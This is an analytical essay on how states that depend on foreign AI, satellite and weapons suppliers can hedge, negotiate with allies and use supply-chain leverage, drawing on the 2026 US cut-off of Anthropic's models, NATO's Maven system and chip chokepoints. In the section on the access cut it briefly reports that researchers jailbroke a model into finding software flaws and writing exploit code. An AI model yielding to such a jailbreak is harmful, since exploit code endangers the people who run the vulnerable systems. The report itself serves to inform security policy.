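In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives toward the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection to the satellite internet service Starlink and washed ashore. Accounts of why have changed. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account, and Gupta uses the corrected version. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had separately ordered a cut in coverage over parts of southern Ukraine in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

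In both versions of the Crimea story, one businessman decided whether a country's attack could go ahead. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation, and Isaacson reports that Musk feared a nuclear response. So a supplier's veto might sometimes prevent escalation that would threaten strategic stability. But a government that relies on the service cannot know in advance when its supplier will use that veto, or whether the supplier will judge the risk well.

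Governments can also use private suppliers to control what others see. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American imaging company Planet Labs said that, at the White House's request, it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, with case-by-case exceptions. States without their own satellites had fewer ways to check what the United States said about the war. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's wartime access to American commercial satellite images for several days.

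India has a slower version of the problem with its French Rafale fighters. According to Gupta, France kept the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic-warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. This limits what India can do even if France never switches anything off.

In early 2025, people in Europe speculated that the American F-35 fighter had a kill switch that would let the United States disable it. The Pentagon office that runs the programme denied this, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. But the aircraft depends on regularly updated files to help it recognise enemy radars and missiles, and most foreign users rely on laboratories in the United States to prepare those files. Without updates, the aircraft would still fly but would become less able to survive against an enemy that kept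 changing its defences.

### The June 2026 access cut

Each of these cases involved one service or one kind of weapon. In June 2026 the US government ordered a company to block all foreigners from using its most advanced AI models.

Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the new members were based in 15 countries, though Anthropic would not name them.

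On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

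The order thus applied to citizens of every country except the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the European Union as losing Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, following weeks of negotiation. Techzine mentions only an invitation to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so the agency may not have started using the model. Some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not explicitly mention.

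The government did not publish the directive, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

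Officials also worried about who was using the models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions concern that the technology might be diverted to users whom Washington wanted to exclude. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government complained that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

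Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could write the same attack code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if these results are right, the behaviour that prompted the order was already available from a Chinese model.

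On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the controls 18 days after the order. Anthropic's notices support 12 June for the shutdown and 26 June for the partial return of Mythos 5, though Chatham House dates the shutdown a day later and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates the partial return to 30 June.

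In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Foreign governments were not party to the agreement and gained no right to notice or appeal.

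Direct access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly for foreigners. In late August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a continuing expansion of access in collaboration with the US government, but did not list the foreign partners that had regained it. By then, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and receive suggested repairs, but could not query the model directly. In October, the administration still had not published its new framework for AI models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) lists several unknowns, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

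Being a close ally did not protect anyone, because the dispute was between Washington and an American company. A second American supplier would not have been a safe fallback either, because in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the US government's request.

The shutdown also hurt Americans, which gave them a reason to press for its end. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to relent. If AI companies learn to check nationality quickly, a future order could cut off only foreigners, who might then wait longer than 18 days to regain access.

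### One patron, several suppliers, open weights or a national stack

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper published before the access cut, recommends four approaches to what it calls sovereign AI, meaning more national control over developing and using the technology. A state can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one AI superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Specialising and sharing mainly improve a state's bargaining position, but a ministry that needs a working system next year must first decide where to get one.

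| Choice | Cost | Capability gap in late 2026 | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patron | Usage fees and political concessions | Little, except for models the patron reserves | One government can stop the whole system |
| Several suppliers | Fees for each, plus staff and regular testing | Little while the best supplier is available, more after a switch | Several governments, or one if the suppliers share a home country |
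| Open-weight models at home | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per server, before staff and electricity | Probably months behind the best | Foreign chips and future versions of the model |
| National stack | Billions of dollars or more | Usually larger, though perhaps small for local languages | Foreign chips in almost every case |

The costs are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Governments tend to announce investment totals that mix public money, private promises and several years of spending, and the price of a server excludes nearly all the surrounding costs.

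Relying on one patron for AI makes most sense for a state that already depends on that patron for its defence. If Japan lost American protection, for example, losing American AI as well would be a smaller problem. Relying on one patron is much riskier for a state whose likely wars are ones its patron would want to stop, because the patron could use AI access to restrain it.

Having several suppliers helps only if they can replace each other. Suppose that in a crisis three foreign governments each have a 10 per cent chance of cutting off their companies' services, independently of one another. A country with a complete system from each, any one of which can do the job, has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all three. But if it builds a single system that needs American cloud services, Chinese hardware and European software to work, the chance of losing that system is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27 per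 cent, compared with 10 per cent if it relied on one supplier. Many plans for diversification don't make clear which of these arrangements they would produce.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. Once a country has a copy on its own machines, nobody can revoke it. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte. A server with eight AI chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes in total, enough for one copy and some working space. One such server might serve an office, but a whole government would need many.

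The best open-weight models are Chinese. Axios wrote in June that they rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's leading public model before Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund reported that the most capable Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The difference may hardly matter for summarising documents, but it matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker with the better model may find a flaw first. An open-weight model may also contain flaws that its developer planted or missed, and the developer could stop publishing new versions.

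Building a national stack usually gives a state less independence than it seems to, because the chips still come from abroad. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, yet its national model project runs on Nvidia chips, as Gupta points out. India's national AI programme has deployed over 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1.1 billion. This money buys control over the model and the training data, and local expertise that would help a government judge foreign systems even if its own model were weaker.

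A country can choose different AI suppliers for different kinds of work. The German Marshall Fund expects European states to move sensitive security work to home-grown systems while businesses keep using American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French firm, and its German counterpart has also changed suppliers. A sensible division would use the newest foreign models for work that can stop for a few weeks, and keep military command and emergency services on systems the state can run alone.

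### What hedging means

The Chatham House paper uses *hedging* to mean buying from several countries. In international relations the word has a more precise meaning, which owes much to the Malaysian political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee. *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), his study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise, defines it as pursuing several policies meant to counteract one another when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. His *Getting Hedging Right* (2021) describes it as a kind of insurance, in which a state avoids taking sides, adopts opposite measures towards rival powers, and keeps a fallback in case relations with one of them go wrong.

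For example, a small state might expand trade with China and join Chinese-led institutions, which helps if China turns out to be a good neighbour. It might also let the American navy use its ports, which helps if China turns out to be a threat. Each policy weakens the other a little, but the state accepts this in order to be protected in either case.

Hedging differs from balancing, in which a state arms itself or finds allies against a threat it has already identified, as Poland has done against Russia. A hedging state has not decided that either power is an enemy and wants to avoid having to decide.

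A government that is hedging has paid for a fallback and can say what would make it switch. This distinguishes hedging from indecision, which can look much the same from the outside because it also produces vague statements and mixed purchases. If officials can't name the second supplier, the cost of keeping it ready and the event that would trigger a switch, the government probably has no hedge.

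Critics think scholars apply the term "hedging" too freely. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that if trading with China while cooperating with the American armed forces counts as hedging, nearly every state in Asia hedges. They would keep the word for states that send ambiguous signals about their security alignment. In their view, only those states give something up, because a great power may do less for a partner whose loyalty it doubts. By their definition Japan, with its American alliance, is not hedging however much it trades with China. In a 2019 critique, Jürgen Haacke wanted a clearer line between managing a risk that may never materialise and responding to a threat that already exists.

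Lim and Cooper's distinction is difficult to apply to AI, because the same cloud contract can be both an ordinary purchase and a signal about security. When the United States treats using a Chinese supplier as a sign of disloyalty, a commercial decision involves the kind of sacrifice they had in mind. Their question about what a state gives up is still useful, because a second supplier may not provide much insurance if adding it takes no money or effort and loses no goodwill.

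### Singapore, India, the UAE and Pakistan

Singapore comes closest to Kuik's description. It lets American ships and aircraft use its bases and has ordered F-35s, but it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and also exercises with China's armed forces. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asia. It based earlier versions on American open-weight models and released one in 2025 based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It can run all of these on its own machines, so it can substitute one for another. Singapore still depends on foreign chips, and the F-35 ties part of its air force to American updates.

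India hedges more in weapons than in computing. It flies French fighters and American patrol aircraft, and it risked American sanctions to buy Russian air-defence missiles. Yet Gupta estimates that 90 per cent of its AI computing runs on American servers, and in February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. Gupta regards this as dependence presented as self-reliance. A more generous reading is that India's market is so large that American companies would fight hard against a long cut-off. That may be true in peacetime, but it is less reassuring in a war with Pakistan that Washington wanted to end quickly.

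The United Arab Emirates tried to work with both the United States and China, then gave up much of this hedge in exchange for access to American chips and models. Talks about buying F-35s stalled in 2021, partly over American worries about Chinese telecommunications equipment. In 2023 the head of the Abu Dhabi company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year, and the Stargate data-centre project came later. The Emirates kept a small hedge in software, where K2 Think, a model that an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, is based on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen.

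Pakistan has fewer alternatives. China supplied 81 per cent of its arms imports in 2020–24, according to SIPRI. Pakistan also flies American F-16s, but American contractors monitor how it uses them, and it can't count on getting spare parts in a war with India. Little is publicly known about which AI systems its armed forces use. Because Pakistan has nuclear weapons, a supplier able to inspect or alter its warning or command software would be more dangerous than one that could only cut off supply. For those systems, simpler software that Pakistani officers fully control may be safer than a more capable foreign product.

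### Does ambiguity bring influence?

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that technological swing states like Singapore, India and South Korea can influence rules they could not impose by staying ambiguous about their geopolitical alignment. People cannot easily see why an AI system behaves as it does, so rivals have trouble judging each other's systems from technical evidence alone. That makes certification, auditing and disclosure more important, and a state on good terms with both sides could help to run them.

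In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which researchers from American and Chinese institutions, among others, agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The meeting would have been harder to hold in Washington or Beijing. But agreeing on research topics required little of the great powers, and it gave Singapore no say over who may use their models.

Ambiguity may do harm when a state wants access to a scarce product. If Semafor's report about the South Korean telecommunications company is right, the company's links to China were part of the case for withholding Mythos. That is only one reported complaint, and it concerns a company rather than the South Korean government. The Emirates obtained their largest AI deals after promising to reduce Chinese ties. Their earlier ambiguity may have led Washington to offer more, but they had to give up much of that ambiguity to get the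 deals.

The effect of ambiguity is also hard to separate from that of wealth or industry. India has a very large market and South Korea makes memory chips that AI companies need, so both would have influence whatever their diplomatic style. A fair test would compare them with similarly capable states that have clearly chosen a side, such as Japan. If Japan has just as much say over AI rules, ambiguity explains little of India's or South Korea's influence.

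### When hedging fails

A great power can make its offer exclusive, as the United States did with the Emirates. The United States treated Turkey more harshly, although Turkey was a NATO member and helped to make the F-35. When Turkey received Russian S-400 air-defence missiles in 2019, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme, arguing that the Russian system could collect information about the aircraft. Turkey lost access to a better aircraft and could not connect the Russian missiles to NATO's air defences.

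Turkey's missiles also illustrate the problem of interoperability, or getting different systems to work together. With AI, this problem tends to develop gradually as staff learn one company's tools, programmers write for its interfaces, and years of records accumulate in its formats. A government may have a contract with a second supplier and still need at least a year to move the work across. It can reduce this problem by requiring open data formats and regularly running real tasks on the second system, but it would pay for the extra work every year.

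In a crisis, a great power may demand that a hedging state pick a side, and the state's suppliers may make that choice for it. Gupta considers two countries at war that depend on the same cloud company, as India and Pakistan might. No international rule requires the company to stay neutral or give notice before it stops serving one of them. Its home government could also order it to act, and either country might mistake an ordinary outage for a hostile decision.

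The fallback is also most likely to fail when it is needed, because if Washington cut off several countries together, they would all look for the same spare servers and the same few engineers. A government can find out in peacetime how exposed it is by switching off its main supplier for a day and recording which services stop. It should then run a two-week test, since the June 2026 cut lasted longer than that.

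## Setting terms with a great-power ally

A second cloud provider solves only part of the problem for a state that relies on the United States for protection as well as software. Japan, Poland and Australia would still want American forces to help defend them in a war, and would have little say over the AI those forces used. But they can negotiate the terms of cooperation before a crisis.

### Abandonment and entrapment

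Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. One is abandonment, in which its partner fails to give the help that the alliance requires. The other is entrapment, in which the ally has to fight in its partner's war over interests it does not share.

A state can make its partner less likely to abandon it by hosting more troops, backing the partner's policies or building its own forces around the partner's plans. But these steps also make it harder to stay out of a war that the partner provokes, and a partner that feels sure of support may take more risks. Keeping some distance reduces the danger of being drawn into such a war but gives the partner less reason to help.

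Adversaries also watch how firmly a state commits to its ally. Snyder noted that a vague commitment gives the state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm one does more to deter the adversary. In 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, clearly warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but the warning came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning could have prevented the war.

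How much an ally can demand depends on which side needs the other more. A weaker ally usually needs direct help to defend itself. The stronger one may be able to survive alone but still want to keep its rival from gaining the weaker ally's territory and industry. During the Cold War, this concern gave a militarily weak Western Europe some influence over the United States. Japan has similar influence today because Washington does not want China to dominate East Asia.

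Snyder thought the dilemma was milder with two superpowers than with several great powers. American allies now have to consider both China and Russia. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) describes a "decoupling dilemma": if Washington holds back when Russia makes nuclear threats in Europe, South Korea and Japan may doubt its promises to them, but a strong nuclear response in Asia could alarm Europeans.

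### Shared software and less time to consult

When allies pool data and use the same command software, the patron's forces may come to rely on the smaller ally's sensors, which gives the patron a stronger reason not to abandon that ally. But if a Japanese radar helps American software find a Chinese missile launcher and the United States destroys it, China may treat Japan as a participant in the attack before the Japanese cabinet has even met.

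*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that AI could strain allied decision-making by speeding up combat and by giving enemies a new way to sow mistrust. For example, a forged recording of a minister promising neutrality might work even if it fooled people for only an hour. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that shorter decision times may undermine hotlines, which help only if leaders can talk before their forces act.

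Consultation also guards against mistakes. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models how a coalition's decision rules affect both the credibility of its deterrent and the risk of escalation. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose three governments judge each warning independently, and each recognises 90 per cent of real attacks but mistakes 5 per cent of false alarms for attacks.

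| Who must agree before the coalition acts | Chance of acting on a real attack | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% |

Suppose all three use the same warning software and believe whatever it reports. They will always agree, so the coalition acts on 90 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms whatever its voting rule. Under unanimity, the chance of acting on a false alarm rises from one in 8,000 to one in 20. Real allies would fall somewhere between these extremes, and the United States could act alone anyway. But an ally that wants its opinion to be useful in a crisis should keep at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the common system.

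### What an ally can ask about nuclear forces

Allies under extended deterrence already have some channels for consultation. A NATO nuclear mission needs political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the relevant national leaders, according to *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*. According to Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, the American B61-12 bombs assigned to such missions remain under US command and control, even though the host countries take part and are moving to F-35 aircraft that can carry them. Japan and the United States have joint guidelines on extended deterrence, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command says reinforce their existing consultation procedures.

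These promises have always depended on there being enough time. NATO's Athens guidelines of 1962 provided for consultation on nuclear use "time and circumstances permitting", and faster warfare makes that condition harder to meet.

An ally can first ask who would decide on a launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, recounts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. Even if they all did, software could still mislead the people who decide, so an ally needs to ask about earlier steps as well:

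- In early warning, how do American officers combine the ally's warnings with their own, and can they see which sensor and software produced an alert? Who tells the ally when that software changes?
- In conventional war, does American targeting software mark radars, command posts and launchers that may have a nuclear role? Would Washington ask before striking one with the ally's data or from its bases?
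- In a fast-moving crisis, which military actions could go ahead while allied leaders were still talking?

Washington would probably answer some of these questions only in general terms. It would refuse to disclose launch procedures, detailed target lists, weaknesses in its warning software or how well it can track a particular submarine. It has a good reason, since an enemy could hide its launchers better if it knew how the United States finds them. Washington may also simply want to keep its freedom to act.

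A practical compromise would let a few cleared allied officials observe an exercise in which the warning system gives a false alarm. They could see whether officers questioned the alert and when someone called the allies, without learning how the sensors work. But they could not confirm that the real system would behave the same way.

### NATO's Maven Smart System

The American company Palantir developed the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors to help officers plan operations and identify targets. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, drawing on The Times, gives the example of a Russian air assault division moving close to Estonia. Maven would quickly flag the movement and could cut NATO's reaction time from hours to minutes.

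NATO finalised its purchase of Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled warfighting system, on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The allies agreed to buy it without considering competing bids (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026) and now has more than 10,000 users (SIGNAL Media, *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*).

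Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven project, told SIGNAL Media that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. Maven can also run AI models from different developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO could drop one model without replacing the whole system.

Member states keep some control over what they contribute. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag attached to the image can keep it out of the targeting software. That is safer than relying on busy officers to remember the condition. The country should still check what happens to conclusions drawn from the image. If an AI-written summary mentions a vehicle seen only in that image but carries no tag, the vehicle could end up on a target list.

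European worries about American control grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries, and Ukrainian and European officials suspected a connection. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system as Europeans fear*).

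Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, told Gray that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but David's account of NATO's servers supports him. Even if both are right, NATO still depends on Palantir to write good updates, because its control over updates only lets it reject bad ones. That control also doesn't make NATO independent of Washington, since two US Army officers lead the project and the alliance's top commander is an American general.

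Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" to give a private company's employees access to the national military database. Mosley says customers can run the software without Palantir's staff.

France plans to have its own system, Arcadia, ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, wants a European alternative within two years, and Germany's shortlist excludes Palantir. A person familiar with the shortlist told Reuters that the candidates should meet about 80 per cent of Germany's needs within a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. That may be enough, unless the missing 20 per cent includes reliable links to allied forces. Even unfinished alternatives should give these governments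 more bargaining power with Palantir.

### AUKUS and Japan

Australia, Britain and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but a second part covers AI and autonomy. In an April 2023 trial in Britain, the three countries operated uncrewed air and ground vehicles as one group, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced plans to use common AI software on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines.

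Each country decides where to send its own aircraft, but Australia does not control what the United States does with information from an Australian patrol. If the shared software helped an Australian crew find a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles, China might conclude that Australia was helping to prepare an attack on China's nuclear deterrent. Australia would therefore gain more from a rule about when it shares such detections with the United States than from owning a larger share of the software.

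The United States also controls exports of its own technology. In September 2024 it exempted much of its defence trade with Australia and Britain from licensing, but kept a list of technologies that still needed approval. Britain has continued to deepen its ties with Washington, announcing a separate partnership on AI and autonomy on 22 September 2026. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that some British policymakers worry about kill switches and about becoming more dependent on an ally they do not trust.

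Japan has divided its most important defence projects between partners. In December 2022 it agreed to build a new fighter with Britain and Italy. The three countries signed a treaty a year later to manage the programme, and they aim to have the aircraft in service in 2035. The same month the treaty was signed, Japan and the United States agreed to research AI for drones that could fly alongside the fighter.

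When Japan developed the F-2 fighter with the United States, Washington withheld the source code for the flight controls, and Japanese engineers had to write their own. Japan wanted more freedom to modify its next fighter, so it shares control of the design with Britain and Italy, and works with Washington only on AI for the accompanying drones. It could still lose some of that freedom if the drones' software contained American code that Japan needed permission to change or share with its European partners. Keeping that code separate from the fighter's own systems would limit the problem.

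*Unintended Beneficiaries of Military AI* (Cai and Zhang, 2025) places Japan and Australia among the American allies that build interdependence through joint development and data sharing. Japan fits this description only partly. Its fighter programme gives it an alternative to American designs, but it will keep flying American F-35s and relying on American nuclear protection.

### The case for closer integration

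Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads AI work on the Maven project, argues that fast data sharing among NATO's 32 members strengthens deterrence. Some hostile armies have recent experience of autonomous warfare that most NATO forces lack, and Lubecke thinks the alliance can compensate by pooling its members' data. Otherwise, an enemy might see a weakness and miscalculate. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) also regards integration as the source of NATO's advantage, but warns that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

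Integration could even give leaders more time to consult. Suppose Russian troops need 12 hours to reach a border and NATO takes six hours to recognise what they are doing, leaving its leaders six hours to decide. If software recognises the movement in ten minutes, leaders have almost 12 hours. But they gain nothing if commanders use the extra time to move their own forces sooner and Russia responds in kind. The allies could agree beforehand to reserve some of that time for political decisions.

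An ally that takes part can also influence how others use the system. It can attach conditions to its data and send officers to the headquarters that run exercises. France and Germany have some of this influence, though neither has bought Maven for its own forces. A French general is vice chief of staff at NATO's military headquarters, and a German general commands the centre where NATO tested the system in a 2026 exercise.

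Most evidence for Maven's benefits comes from people who run or sell it. About 550 people have used it in exercises at that centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Exercises can show whether Maven helps staff work faster, but not whether it makes Russia less likely to attack.

Integration also creates lasting dependence. Ariga (2026) argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* that allies whose systems work closely with American ones become tied to American update schedules, testing methods and technical standards. Allies will usually get better terms if they negotiate before training their staff and moving their data.

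### Terms an ally could negotiate

A government can obtain consultation most easily when its great-power ally needs its territory. It could require Washington to ask before launching autonomous attacks from bases in the host country or using the host's data to strike forces with a nuclear role. The agreement should name who responds to these requests, how long they have and what happens if no one responds in time.

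Japan's experience shows that a narrow definition can weaken a consultation rule. Since 1960 the United States has had to consult Tokyo before using bases in Japan for certain combat operations elsewhere. The two governments have never publicly held such a consultation. American forces used the bases heavily during the Vietnam War, but the governments treated that use as falling outside the rule.

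National control over forces and data should mean that an ally's own officers approve attacks by its weapons and decide which data leaves its servers. Its bargaining power comes partly from data that others lack. In August 2026, Ukraine gave Britain access to battlefield data for training military AI in return for help with research and development. An ally with years of recordings of Chinese submarines or Russian jamming could seek a similar trade. But it can't take back data that a partner has already copied. Its control over weapons may also become nominal if an officer has only a few seconds to reject a shared system's recommendation.

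For joint testing, Ariga suggests that countries in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, make common standards a condition of procurement. These could cover audits, documentation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The United States depends on allied chip suppliers, which gives the allies some leverage.

Speed is the main obstacle to allied testing. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for deploying frontier models within 30 days of public release. If allied testers needed 90 days, American units could have been using a model for two months when the results arrived. A short standard test before each deployment and a longer one afterward would be more realistic. A model that passed both could still fail against an enemy who had found a new way to deceive it.

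Incident reports would help allies avoid repeating each other's mistakes. In the Iran war, an American strike hit a school, allegedly because of outdated data. Cole and Wilkinson write that an AI system reportedly identified the target and human reviewers missed the error. Another armed force using similar software would need to know whether to correct the data, the model or the review procedure.

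Washington has a reason to exchange reports of AI failures with its allies, because one ally's bad data could corrupt a model they all use. But armed forces tend to keep embarrassing failures secret, especially when a war crimes investigation might follow. Allies could start with near misses and technical faults that killed nobody, which their governments would find easier to admit.

Continued service in wartime is the hardest term to secure. Snyder observed that a state can restrain an ally by threatening not to support it, so a patron has reason to avoid an unconditional promise. The patron has more to lose by cutting off service if its own forces need the ally's data. The United States had trouble giving up an AI supplier during a war. Ariga points out that American forces still used Claude in targeting operations against Iran after the United States banned Anthropic's products in February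 2026. This example suggests that allies have more leverage if they supply something the American military uses every day, but most allies mainly receive American technology.

A contract could require advance notice of any cut-off, but the US government could override it with an export order, and a court probably could not restore service in time. The smaller state would be better protected if it had a working copy on its own computers, permission to keep using it, and local engineers able to repair it. The copy would become less useful with age. A map display might stay useful for years, but software that recognises Russian jamming could need new data within weeks.

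## Using supply-chain leverage and pooling resources

A great power has more reason to keep an agreement with a smaller ally if breaking it would damage the great power's own interests. Some smaller states have this leverage because they make things that AI developers can't do without. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that controlling a chokepoint of this kind would help a middle power in almost any future. It would help most if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have the motive and the ability to keep its best systems to itself.

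The June 2026 access cut is a reason for caution about supply-chain leverage. It applied to Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese users along with everyone else, even though American AI companies depend on all three places for their chips.

### A test for leverage

A supplier state has real leverage over a buyer if it meets four conditions:

- the buyer cannot quickly replace the supplier;
- the state can control what its own firms sell;
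- the buyer would suffer soon after a cut-off;
- the state can withstand retaliation.

The third condition matters most in a crisis. If the buyer has stocks for $S$ months and needs $R$ months to find a substitute, a cut-off begins to hurt after $S$ months, and the harm lasts for about $R-S$ months. An embargo on memory chips would not affect a buyer with two months of stock if the war ended after six weeks. A ban on new chipmaking machines works even more slowly, because factories can keep using the machines they have. The factories would be affected much sooner if the manufacturer's engineers stopped repairing those machines.

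The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light but can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory repeats the printing steps. South Korea's leverage comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data. Taiwan's comes mainly from TSMC, which manufactures the processors that companies such as Nvidia design. The market shares below are for 2025, and the times are rough estimates.

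| | Dutch lithography | South Korean HBM | Taiwanese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | All EUV machines and most immersion DUV machines | About 80% | About 70% of contract chipmaking, perhaps 90% of the most advanced processors |
| Time to replace | A decade or more for EUV | Two to four years | Five years or more |
| State's control over its firms | Partial, because US law also applies | Partial, because US law also applies | Strong at home, though US law also applies |
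| When a buyer would suffer | Within months if servicing stops, after years if only sales stop | Within months | Within weeks or months |
| Ability to withstand US retaliation | Financially good, militarily poor | Poor | Very poor |

Some recent cases support the estimated replacement times. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using an older process than its most advanced one in Taiwan. Samsung, already one of the world's largest memory makers, reportedly needed about 18 months to get one generation of HBM approved by Nvidia. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for a working chip.

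Taiwan's government has also shown that it can restrict chip exports. In September 2025 it restricted exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, but suspended the measure within days. Threatening the United States would be far harder for any of the three, because they all rely on American military support.

### The Dutch dispute over sales to China

The first Trump administration lobbied the Netherlands to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

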